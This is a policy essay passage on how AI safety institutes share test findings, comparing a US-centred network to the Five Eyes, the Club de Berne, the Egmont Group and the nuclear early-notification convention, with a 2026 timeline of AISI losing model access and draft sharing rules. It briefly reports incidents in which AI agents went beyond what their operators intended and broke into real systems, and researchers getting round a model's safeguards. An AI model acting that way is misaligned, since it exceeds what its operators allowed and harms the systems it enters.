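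A spoke may also avoid links with other spokes because it fears they will weaken the hub's commitment. South Korean officials worried that closer ties with Japan would let Washington hand responsibility for their defence to Tokyo, and Eisenhower did intend roughly that. AI safety bodies could face a similar problem. If Japan and South Korea built a strong joint testing programme, CAISI might decide they no longer needed its results.

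### When partners cheat

A government that receives a secret report often has no direct way to tell whether it is true or complete, whereas Japanese officials could see American troops on their own soil. In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), the political scientist James Igoe Walsh treats this as a problem of cheating. A partner may withhold what it knows to protect a source or keep an advantage, distort a report to influence another government's policy, or free-ride by using what others collect while contributing little itself.

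According to Walsh, mutual trust is enough for governments to share intelligence when they want similar things, because neither gains much by misleading the other. When their interests differ, hierarchy can replace trust. A powerful government pays, trains or protects a weaker partner's intelligence service, and in return supervises the service's work. The powerful government pays for the supervision and the weaker one loses independence, so the arrangement makes sense only if the first values the intelligence enough and the second values the support enough.

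The US had such a relationship with the Gehlen Organization, which the US Army and later the CIA funded and supervised. The organization became West Germany's foreign intelligence service in 1956. Despite this supervision, Heinz Felfe, who rose to lead its work against Soviet spies, was a Soviet agent. West German police did not arrest him until 1961.

Hierarchy protects the hub from dishonest spokes, but it doesn't help a spoke that doubts the hub. American officials could inspect the Gehlen Organization's files, while the Germans had no right to inspect files in Washington. In an AI network with an American hub, most of the valuable findings would go from the hub to the spokes, so the spokes would have more reason than the hub to worry about being cheated. Unless the hub let them inspect its test records, they would have to trust it or run their own tests.

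Even a powerful country may not get access to a partner's sources. Around 2000, Germany's foreign intelligence service began giving the United States reports from an Iraqi informant known as Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American leaders used these claims to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but the CIA did not interview him until 2004. He had made up the laboratories. The German service had doubts about him and had not set out to deceive anyone. Even an honest partner can therefore badly mislead recipients who cannot examine the source.

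Walsh argued in *Intelligence-Sharing in the European Union* (2006) that the EU's arrangements made it easier for governments to exchange intelligence but did not overcome their mistrust. Similarly, the Network's joint tests can help members compare methods, but they do not show whether CAISI or AISI has held back an alarming result.

### The Five Eyes and the Club de Berne

The Five Eyes partners trust one another even though one member dominates the network. In 1946 Britain and the US agreed to exchange their work on foreign communications with as few exceptions as possible. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later. Because sharing is the default, withholding something is more awkward than it would be if every exchange required a separate decision. Officers also work in one another's agencies, so partners see part of how a report was produced as well as the finished version.

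The US contributes the most and can use that position to punish a partner. In the mid-1980s New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons, and the US sharply reduced the intelligence it supplied. New Zealand stayed in the alliance and kept working with the other partners, but under the third-party rule they could not pass on American reports without American consent. A spoke can therefore lose access over a dispute unrelated to how it handles secrets.

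The Club de Berne had no comparable centre. It began around 1969 as an informal group of Western European security services. In 1971 its members set up a system of encrypted telegrams, code-named Kilowatt, to share information about Palestinian armed groups. The system connected 18 services, including those of Israel and the US, and a member could send a warning to all the others at once.

The historian Aviva Guttmann found these telegrams in Swiss archives and describes them in *Operation Wrath of God* (2025). The services sent each other names, travel movements, vehicle details and safe house locations. Governments that publicly kept their distance from Israel cooperated with it closely in secret. A multilateral group can therefore exchange sensitive details without a hub to collect and distribute them.

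Guttmann also found that the exchange helped Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, kill Palestinians in Europe whom it linked to terrorism. Mossad began the killings after Palestinian gunmen attacked the Israeli team at the 1972 Munich Olympics, and information from European services helped it identify and find its targets. The services kept sharing after press reports pointed to Israel, and they even sent Mossad results from their investigations of the killings. The members trusted one another to keep secrets, but the exchange placed few limits on how a recipient used them. An AI network with the same weakness could help one member's hackers attack systems that another member was trying to protect.

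The telegrams are strong evidence of what services sent but much weaker evidence of what they withheld, because a service that kept a report to itself left no telegram in the Swiss files. The members also had an unusually clear common purpose, since they were sharing information about armed groups that threatened several of them and that few had a reason to protect. With frontier AI, a government may have to report a danger in a product its own economy depends on.

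In a group without a hub, each member can decide for itself how to respond when another becomes unreliable. After Austrian police raided their country's domestic intelligence service in 2018 and seized files, foreign services became more cautious about sharing with it. In a pure hub-and-spoke network, the hub decides whether a suspect member keeps receiving information, and the other spokes may never learn about the problem.

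Neither group is a pure example of its type. The Five Eyes members have links with one another as well as with Washington, and the US took part in Kilowatt. But the comparison shows that governments can exchange secrets without a hub. Kilowatt's small group of professional intelligence services did so for years, with a common threat and a secure line. The Network is smaller than Kilowatt was, but its published agreements provide no secure line, and its members agree less about the threat.

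### Watching partners and cutting them off

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a central position in a network becomes a source of power. A state with access to a hub can watch what others send through it (the panopticon effect) and can cut others off (the chokepoint effect).

Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. Neither government owned the company, but both could make it comply. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it, and that having important companies on its territory is not enough.

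An AI hub could use both effects. If Japan, Kenya and France sent all their incident reports to Washington, American officials would learn which foreign hospitals and power grids were vulnerable. This knowledge might help them send better warnings, but it would also be valuable to American intelligence agencies. Direct links between partners would reduce what the hub saw, as long as the messages did not also pass through American systems.

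The US government used a chokepoint when it asked developers in September to withhold models from AISI, although it asked informally, whereas Farrell and Newman would expect it to use legal authority. The developers complied anyway. They depend on the government in many ways, so officials may not need a specific law to influence them.

Cutting partners off gives them a reason to look for another route, but it may not work. After the US restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, Britain, France and Germany created a payment channel called INSTEX so that some trade could continue. Companies feared American penalties, and the channel closed in 2023 after completing a single transaction. A separate link between European AI safety bodies could fail in the same way if developers were too afraid of the US government to use it.

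### Do these lessons carry over to AI?

Unlike most military protection, information can be copied and passed on. An American division in South Korea cannot defend Japan at the same time, but the United States can send a test result to both countries, and either could then give it to Australia. This weakens the hub, because every partner that receives a finding becomes another possible supplier. Originator control, which requires recipients to get the originator's permission before sharing a finding, restores some of the hub's power, but only as long as recipients obey it, and a determined partner can break the rule in seconds.

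Copying also changes how negative connections work. If Japan has the full American report on a model, a British copy of that report is worth almost nothing to it, so the theory holds even more strongly than it does for protection. But a separate British test can reveal a mistake in the American one, so it may be worth more to Japan if Japan already has an American result for comparison. A strong hub therefore discourages spokes from forwarding reports to one another, but not necessarily from running independent tests and exchanging the results.

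Company ownership of the models weakens the hub in normal times. Washington commanded the troops it promised to Japan, but Anthropic and OpenAI own their models, so they can give AISI access directly, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and can withhold information that CAISI would like to pass on. In a dispute, American jurisdiction strengthens the hub because the White House can put more pressure on the companies than a foreign government can. The EU is a partial exception, since developers that want to sell there have to deal with a regulator that has legal powers. Rhee also had leverage over Washington, and got his treaty by showing that he could cause trouble.

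When test results are hard to check, the hub has more control, but its partners have less trust in what it tells them. Suppose that one new model in five has a dangerous ability, and that the hub's testers always find it but the hub conceals it half the time. A model that the hub calls safe then still has about an 11% chance of being dangerous. That chance doesn't change if two spokes compare the assurances they received and find that they match. Now suppose that one spoke can run its own test, which detects 70% of dangerous models and gives no false alarms. If that test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%.

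These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why links between spokes cannot replace access to models. Partners who compare notes can detect a hub that tells them different things, but not one that tells them all the same falsehood. The hub's advantage is greatest before a model's release, when it may be the only government with access. After release, partners can run many of the tests themselves.

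In Cha's account, the hub controlled its spokes because they might start a war. With frontier AI, the danger that partners want to restrain may begin in the hub, because most of the leading developers are in the likely hub's own country. This weakens the argument that the hub's control makes everyone safer, though it does not reduce the hub's power. The hub could still prevent a careless spoke from leaking attack methods, but it would have less reason to share news of a danger that embarrassed its own government or one of its largest companies.

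## Preparing for a hub that withholds information or loses its lead

AISI lost access to new American models in September 2026, the closest any AI safety body has come to a real test of hub failure. The interruption lasted only weeks, but it followed a summer of American limits on foreign access and affected the best-connected partner.

### How AISI lost access and regained it

AISI's position looked secure during the summer. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Reuters that the institute had pre-release access to almost every frontier model, as Sandle reported. That summer, the US government began deciding who else could use American models.

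On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the statement mentions no exception for allied governments.

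Officials had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of those safeguards. The officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went back to a set of US organisations first.

Later limits came as requests. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was choosing which organisations got restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary.

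AISI itself lacked access to a new model at the start of September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to US organisations but not to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week, so it had not lost access to every developer. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, which did not explain the missing model. Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that some people in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models from then on.

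On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the decision. Narayan had lobbied privately for the reversal, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

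### Confirmed facts and press reports

Anthropic confirmed publicly that only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and de Zoete confirmed that AISI did not have it. The evidence for the White House request comes from anonymous sources, including a senior US official who told Politico the reason for it and a British official who confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Stan found no comment from the White House or either company. The wording of the request is not public.

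Accounts also differ on how forceful the instruction was and when it was given. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, the instruction was several weeks old when Politico reported it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the usual figure of 17 days for the interruption, which matches the time between the two press reports. The interruption lasted five to six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

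There is better evidence that AISI has access again. On 3 December, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written parliamentary answer that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (*USA*, Reed and Elmore, 2026). He did not name the models, so it is unclear whether AISI eventually received Mythos 5.1. He also did not say whether US agencies still go first.

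The reported request was to delay AISI's access to the models until after the American review. But a delay that lasts until release has the same effect as a refusal. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and AISI needs 10 days to test it. An American review of 14 days leaves AISI enough time. If the review takes the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, AISI gets the model on the same day as the public. The two governments could avoid this by testing in parallel, as they did in 2024.

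For Mythos 5.1, the delay did amount to a refusal of pre-release testing. According to TechSpot, Anthropic built Mythos 5.1 on the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which it sold to the public, so AISI could still test Fable. But Fable's safeguards block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science, so those tests could understate what the underlying model can do.

### The American case for reviewing first

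The US government has a reasonable argument for going first. A model that finds software flaws will find some in American government systems, and officials may want to repair them before anyone else sees the results. Every additional tester also adds a place from which the model or the findings could escape. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the minister told Parliament that AISI itself was among the organisations reporting incidents that summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended.

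However, Britain and the US run much of the same software. If American agencies repair a flaw first, British hospitals remain exposed, and attackers can sometimes work out the flaw by studying the repair. The concern about leaks is also weaker for Mythos 5.1, because several US organisations already had it when AISI did not. Some of them may have been defending the systems that Washington wanted to secure, but each was another possible source of a leak.

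A second tester might also have helped the US government in June. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested, including one of its smallest, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings, so an independent check by AISI would have carried more weight. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, some of which a review without AISI may miss.

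On balance, the argument supports a short head start with a known end date, but not withholding a warning, because American officials can tell partners which systems are at risk without handing over the model.

### Three older interruptions

New Zealand's dispute with the US over nuclear ships shows how long an interruption in intelligence sharing can last. The dispute escalated in February 1985, when New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan. Washington cut back intelligence sharing and military exercises, and in August 1986 it suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. The intelligence relationship did not fully recover until 2009, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable.

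The cut may have been smaller than it appeared. The journalist Nicky Hager argued in *Secret Power* (1996) that New Zealand's signals intelligence agency kept working within the alliance much as before. In 1989, New Zealand opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai. Prime Minister David Lange had presented it as a step towards independence, but Hager found that it served the alliance too. New Zealand had thus added to its own capacity without leaving the network.

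The interruption to Ukraine's intelligence was much shorter but more dangerous. After President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, the US paused military aid and then intelligence. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the intelligence pause on 5 March. The pause ended on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. During the pause, the US government also suspended Ukraine's access to a programme that supplied commercial satellite images, including those of the American company Maxar. As with AISI, the US government could cut off information supplied by a private company as well as its own reports.

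France continued to send intelligence to Ukraine, but European governments had fewer satellites and could not immediately replace everything. Russian forces retook most of the ground that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region that month. Some Ukrainian soldiers blamed the pause, though the Russian advance had started earlier. In January 2026 President Macron claimed that France now supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. Outsiders cannot check that figure, and a share of reports would not show how important those reports were.

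The third case, which involved no quarrel, is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that defenders everywhere can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Hundreds of organisations in many countries can assign the numbers, but the US government pays MITRE, a non-profit, to run the system. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that its contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and the service continued without interruption.

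The scare still led members of the board to announce a foundation to give the catalogue independent funding, and a Luxembourg response centre to promote a decentralised numbering system. The EU opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, but a 2022 directive had already required it, so the scare cannot have been the main cause. These alternatives could slow defenders down if one flaw receives several unrelated numbers.

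| Case | What stopped | For how long | Substitutes at the time | What partners built afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026 | Pre-release access to some American models | 17 days by press reports; five to six weeks for Mythos 5.1 | Released models, open-weight models, earlier results | Renewed partnership with Canada; Paris declaration; no replacement for American models |
| New Zealand, from 1985 | Much American intelligence, exercises, the defence guarantee | About 24 years until full intelligence ties | Its own agency and the other Five Eyes partners, within the third-party rule | Waihopai station; closer defence work with Australia |
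| Ukraine, 2025 | American intelligence and some satellite images | About a week | Its own sources, France and other European governments | More European intelligence |
| CVE catalogue, 2025 | Nothing, though funding came within a day of lapsing | No interruption | Existing records, which others had copied | Independent foundation; decentralised numbering; the EU database, already planned |

In each case partners had to manage with what they already had. Waihopai opened four years after the dispute began, and the alternatives to the CVE catalogue were not ready when they might have been needed. The length of an interruption also depended on its cause. Ukraine and the hub reached an agreement within days, and a contract was enough to resolve the CVE problem. New Zealand refused to give up its policy, which it made law in 1987, and the dispute lasted for decades. An AI safety body should therefore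 prepare most carefully for disputes in which its own government is unlikely to back down, such as one over regulating American companies.

The list includes only cases where something went wrong, so it cannot show how often hubs fail. The cases also differ in how much harm a missed report could do. In a war, a week without targeting data can lead to deaths, while AISI could spend 17 days testing older models.

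### When a hub's lead fades

A hub can also become less useful without withholding anything. *Networking Hegemony* (2020), by the political scientists Matteo Dian and Hugo Meijer, describes how the American alliance system in Asia changed from a hub-and-spokes structure to a more networked order. The bilateral treaties remained in force, but America's allies added direct ties with one another and joined small groups that often included the US.

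Japan and Australia signed a declaration on security cooperation in 2007, and later agreed to protect each other's secrets and host each other's forces. Japan and South Korea found it harder to cooperate directly. In June 2012 South Korea pulled out of an intelligence agreement with Japan less than an hour before the signing, after protests at home about military ties with its former coloniser. In December 2014 the two governments settled for an arrangement in which each passed information about North Korea's weapons to the US, which could pass it to the other. This was almost pure hub-and-spoke sharing, and it suited two governments that trusted Washington more than each other.

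Japan and South Korea signed an agreement to share military intelligence directly in November 2016, after North Korea had tested two nuclear devices that year. In 2019 South Korea announced that it would end the agreement during a dispute over trade and wartime labour, then suspended the decision hours before it was due to take effect. The US had pressed South Korea to keep the agreement. In December 2023 the US, Japan and South Korea began to share warnings of North Korean missiles in real time.

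Negative connections, in which a strong tie to the hub reduces a spoke's interest in other spokes, explain only part of this change. The allies had reason to worry about American power and commitment as China grew stronger. But North Korea's weapons also made Japan and South Korea value each other's information more, and Washington promoted the new links. An observer who saw only the growing number of agreements could not tell whether the hub was weakening or was confident and wanted its allies to take on more of the work.

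The pace is a problem for repeating this with AI. Japan and South Korea took more than eleven years to get from the failed signing to real-time warnings, even with American help, while closed models lead open-weight ones on cyber tasks by about half a year.

### What partners can learn without the hub

AISI estimates that recent open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. This gap is a measure of how much partners depend on access to American models. It has narrowed since 2025, so this dependence is shrinking, at least for cyber capabilities.

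Narayan told Parliament that, according to AISI tests published in May, the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, a model that trails the leader by t months can complete tasks 2^(−t/5) times as long, which is 57% at four months and 38% at seven. A partner that tests only open models would therefore study systems that can complete tasks roughly half as long as the best closed models can. The newest closed models have exceeded the trend, so the real difference may be larger.

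Testers can remove an open model's safeguards, repeat a test as often as they like and publish the result without a developer's consent. Nobody can recall a copy after testers have downloaded it, whereas Fable 5 disappeared from every customer's account in one evening. The American pre-release review applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it would not obstruct this testing. Partners with enough computing power could build a shared library of open models and test results that would survive the loss of the hub.

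But a partner would be unwise to count on future open models. Many of the best come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing the weights. A partner that replaced American models with Chinese ones would also still depend on a foreign supplier.

Partners can test closed models sooner, using an ordinary account within days of release, though the safeguards will block some of the most important tests. They can also investigate incidents in their own countries without anyone's permission. The Australian government, for example, could examine the Medicare portal's records to see what OpenAI's agent had done there.

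Partners mainly lose information that never becomes public. Reed's question to Elmore concerned Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. While such a model stays unreleased, a partner without special access cannot test it, and the open-weight estimate helps little because it counts only from release. If developers hold back more of their strongest models for safety reasons, partners could become more dependent on the hub even as open models catch up with released ones.

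Britain cannot currently solve this by law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy. Such powers would give AISI a stronger claim to access from companies that want to do business in Britain, but they would not resolve the conflict if American law forbade those companies to comply, as the June order could have done.

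### Have partners linked up since September?

If spokes form ties with each other when a hub weakens or seems less committed, new ties should have appeared after September, and some did. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October, and the Paris declaration followed in November without the US. Reed and Elmore note that Britain has also promised to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

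Other explanations fit the timing about as well as the prediction does. The partnership with Canada dates from 2024, and the two governments renewed it two days after the Telegraph reported that AISI had regained its access. Officials had probably been preparing the renewal for some time. The Paris declaration came after a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems, which would have given governments a reason to cooperate even if the United States had been fully reliable. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the declaration, so it was hardly an attempt to stop relying on American suppliers.

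The case is weaker still because the agreement between Britain and Australia and the joint project between Singapore and South Korea both began before the interruption. The agreements published since September are a renewal and a broad declaration, and neither gives a new pair of AI safety bodies a channel for sensitive findings. Secret arrangements may exist, and three months is a short time to negotiate a new agreement.

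Britain first responded by lobbying Washington to restore the old link, and succeeded within weeks. In the 1950s, Japan and South Korea likewise each worked harder for a tie to the US than for ties to their neighbours. A partner that can repair its link to the hub will usually prefer that to building a weaker substitute, so a short interruption may change very little. An agreement between, say, Britain and Japan to exchange sensitive results from models that both obtained without American permission would be much better evidence for the prediction. So far neither government has announced one.

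### A stress test

Partners can estimate how well they would cope by imagining one finding and removing one source of information at a time. Suppose CAISI discovers on 1 March that a new closed model can break into a common type of hospital system. The developer releases the model on 1 April. Open-weight models match it four to seven months later, between 1 August and 1 November, after which anyone can run a similar attack without facing the developer's safeguards. A partner needs three weeks to test a model itself, and its hospitals need 90 days to repair their systems. The four-to-seven-month gap comes from AISI, and the other figures are illustrative.

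| What happens | When the partner learns of the danger | Days left before open models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI warns everyone at once | 1 March | 153 to 245 |
| CAISI is silent, but another partner with pre-release access sends a warning | 15 March | 139 to 231 |
| CAISI is silent; the partner tests the released model | 22 April | 101 to 193 |
| The same, but foreign users lose the model for 19 days during the tests | 11 May | 82 to 174 |
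| CAISI is silent and only US organisations get the model | Three weeks after an open model matches it | None |

The hospitals have enough time in the first three cases. In the third, the margin is only 11 days if open models catch up quickly, so a 19-day outage like Fable 5's, from 12 June to 1 July, would make the repairs eight days late. In the last case, the partner starts its repairs three weeks after attackers can get an equally capable model. The table is somewhat optimistic throughout, because criminals may find a way past the closed model's safeguards before any open model matches it.

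A partner can improve its results in the table without a new treaty. Cutting its testing time from three weeks to one gains it 14 days in the third and fourth cases, enough to act in time in the fourth. Faster repairs help in every case and require nothing from the hub. In the last case, only pre-release access or a warning from someone who has it would help in time.

Desk calculations assume that messages arrive, and a drill can check that assumption. One partner could send another a harmless dummy report on a Saturday and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can judge it. The recipient could then try to get consent to pass it to a third government. Partners should run at least one drill without American communication systems or staff, and another with neither the US nor Britain taking part. Since both countries could fail at the same time, the remaining eight members of the Network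 need to know what they could test on their own.

Silent withholding is harder to rehearse for, because a partner cannot list the reports it never received. But it can ask the hub to test an open-weight model that the partner has already tested. If the hub's report leaves out a serious result that both should have found, the partner has grounds to ask why. A complete report is weaker evidence about the hub's candor, because the hub might be candid about a Chinese model and guarded about an American one.

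Partners also need some idea of how likely an interruption is. AISI was without access to at least one important model for 35 to 41 days in 2026, or about a tenth of the year. If that is treated as a 10% chance of failure, it is above the 5% at which a second hub became worthwhile in the connections model and below the 22% at which links among all members did. One bad year for one partner is weak evidence, and AISI kept some of its access during that time. Still, the figure supports paying for a second route before paying for all 45 links among members.

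### Warning signs

There were warning signs before the September interruption. In the 15 weeks before Politico's report, the US government had barred foreigners from two models, asked OpenAI to limit another and adopted a testing framework it would not publish. The press had reported that the government was approving users of restricted models, and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. A partner that tracked these events together would have had good reason to expect trouble. It might also have wrongly expected that AISI would not test OpenAI's Astra, so such signs are a better basis for preparation than for firm predictions.

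The most useful sign is how long the hub takes to supply a model or result after its own testers get it. A partner should record this delay every time, because a rise from five days to twenty is visible well before anyone announces a new policy. It should also track who developers list as pre-release testers. When a foreign institute drops off a list, it may lack time or staff, but the partner should ask the developer and the hub separately and compare their answers.

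A hub that is losing its lead shows different signs from one that is withholding information. CAISI's vacancies and its pause in publishing could mean that it has less to share, even if its officials want to share everything. A rise in the number of dangers that partners or private researchers find first could mean the same. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes new and renegotiated testing agreements in May, so the hub's access to models grew in the same year that its partners' access became less secure. Partners should therefore track what the hub can find separately from what it passes on.

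A sign is useful only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. If the interval doubles, a partner might move testers to released models and ask a second government for its results. If the hub stops supplying a whole class of models, the partner might begin repairs, assuming that the next model will exceed the last known trend. If the gap between closed and open models falls below the 90 days that hospitals need for repairs, the partner can no longer wait for an open model to confirm a danger and should act on a credible warning even without its own test.

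## Writing the rules of a mixed network

A partner can prepare for a failing hub on its own, but it needs the other members to agree on how long the hub may hold a warning and who else may read it. Britain's AISI already shares best practice through both the Network and bilateral partnerships, according to DSIT (2026), the British technology department. Britain and Australia also aim to support the Network's work under their memorandum, according to the Australian Government. But the Network's members have not yet agreed which findings should go through the Network and which through bilateral partnerships. Governments have already had to write such rules for financial crime and nuclear accidents.

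### The Egmont Group

In most countries, banks must report suspicious transactions to a national office called a financial intelligence unit. Several of these units began working together in 1995 as the Egmont Group. The group has grown to 186 members, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*.

Members of the Egmont Group share one encrypted system, the Egmont Secure Web, but an ordinary exchange involves only two of them. A financial intelligence unit that wants to ask many others at once has to explain what connects those countries to the case. Members made 22,538 encrypted exchanges in 2017, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange*. The group had 156 members that July, or 12,090 possible pairs, so the average was fewer than two exchanges per pair that year. Few pairs could justify their own secure line,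 but the common system lets any two members communicate when a case arises.

The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) bind all members. A recipient needs the supplier's permission to use information for anything other than the purpose of its request. This is ordinary originator control, except that the default favours sharing. A unit can name in its request the authorities it wants to inform, such as the police, and may assume that the supplier agrees unless the supplier explicitly refuses. The supplier must explain a refusal and can refuse only for certain reasons, such as that disclosure could harm a criminal investigation. Members adopted this wording in 2022, after a project on obstacles to their exchanges.

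The system is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Units should try to send at least an interim reply within 30 business days, or about six weeks. A unit can set a shorter deadline for an urgent request, but the unit answering it only has to make its best efforts to meet that deadline. Six weeks is between a fifth and a third of the time open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models on cyber tasks.

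The group can also punish a member that mishandles secrets. In July 2017 the heads of the member units suspended Nigeria's unit by consensus. According to the Egmont Group's *Co-Chairs' Statement* (2017), the Nigerian unit had repeatedly failed to address concerns about how it protected confidential information, including information from abroad. Members also doubted that it was independent of Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, a law enforcement agency. The suspension excluded the unit from all the group's events and activities. Nigeria's parliament then passed a law on the unit, and the group lifted the suspension in September 2018, according to Realnews Magazine's *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018). The suspension thus helped to change a national law, even though the group has no troops or courts.

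This penalty worked on a member that needed the group more than the reverse. If an AI network suspended the US, the remaining members would lose more than CAISI would, so the threat of suspension can discipline a careless spoke but would do little to discipline a hub. Membership tests are hard to apply to a hub for the same reason. A strict independence test might raise questions about CAISI, given the former officials' account of informal reporting to a White House office, but few members would want to exclude it.

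Financial intelligence units have their own information to share because banks must report to them by law, while most AI safety bodies depend on a few foreign developers for theirs. Egmont members may refuse to help a partner that gives nothing back. That is reasonable when every member has something to offer, but in an AI network it would cut off the small members that most need warnings.

### Early notification of nuclear accidents

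Egmont members mostly answer requests, whereas governments in the nuclear system send warnings without being asked. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). It came into force a month later, when only Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had agreed to be bound by it. An AI convention could likewise start with a few governments.

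The convention covers accidents that release or are likely to release radioactive material and could affect safety in another country. The government responsible must immediately notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and must notify the IAEA as well. The agency then alerts all the other parties. The notice needs to contain only the nature, time and place of the accident. The government sends details of the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the protective measures as it learns them. Recipients may use these details freely unless the government supplied them in confidence. Every party must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

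This two-stage notice would suit AI well, since testers usually know that something is wrong long before they know why. The choice of routes also makes the system more robust, because a government can contact its neighbours directly if the IAEA is slow, or go through the IAEA if it lacks their contact details.

However, the duty to notify falls on the government with the most reason to stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, probably to Russia's Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied any accident there and sent no notice. Levels in most of Europe were too low to threaten health, and European governments knew about the cloud anyway because they had their own monitors.

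Other governments cannot measure a dangerous AI capability from across a border, so until the developer releases the model or somebody uses it, they depend on those who have tested it. An AI accident can also affect distant countries as easily as nearby ones, since people can run the same model in Nairobi and Oslo on the same day. An AI rule should therefore require notice to all members and cover capabilities that have not yet harmed anyone.

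### Six draft rules

A mixed network could combine Egmont's common system with the IAEA's two-stage notice. These six rules would do that for the Network's ten members, who should test the time limits in drills before they sign.

1. A member that finds a serious danger sends all the others a short warning within a day. Only a testing group, made up of members with secure storage and staff who can repeat the test, receives the technical record.
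2. Recipients may pass the warning to their cyber defence agencies and to operators at risk. For any other onward sharing they ask the supplier, who has 48 hours to refuse with reasons. Silence counts as consent, except for attack details, where it counts as refusal.
3. A member may hold back the technical record for up to 14 days while it repairs its own systems. It may not hold back the warning, and it must tell the others that the hold exists and when it ends.
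4. A second hub keeps a working copy of the message system, the contact list and all warnings, together with encrypted copies of the technical records.
5. Developers accept these rules before testing begins. They have 24 hours to correct errors and mark trade secrets in a technical record, but they cannot veto a warning.
6. A new member must pass a security check and a drill. The others can suspend a member's access to technical records but continue to send it warnings. A member that wants to leave gives a year's notice.

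### Warnings, permission and delay

Members will disagree about what counts as serious. A workable test is whether the behaviour could badly harm people or essential services in another member country before that country would otherwise hear of it. The main alternative is to let the member that found the behaviour choose the recipients each time. This would spare distant members some needless alarms, but political relations would affect who was told, and choosing would take time. Sending everyone the full record would be simpler, but attack details would then be stored in ten places.

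Counting silence as consent makes a large difference when a report has several suppliers. Suppose a recipient needs consent from three suppliers, each of which answers within 48 hours 80% of the time, and nine in ten answers are yes. If all three must explicitly agree, the recipient gets consent in time in 37% of cases. If silence counts as consent, it can go ahead in 78%. The drawback is that a supplier whose staff miss a message loses control of its information, so nervous suppliers may send less or refuse everything as a precaution. Egmont's requirement to explain refusals makes blanket refusals harder.

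A network could forbid any delay in sharing warnings, but the US might then refuse to join, since in September it wanted to secure its own systems first. An unlimited right to delay could leave partners waiting until a warning was useless. Neither the American nor the British government has published a limit on any future delay.

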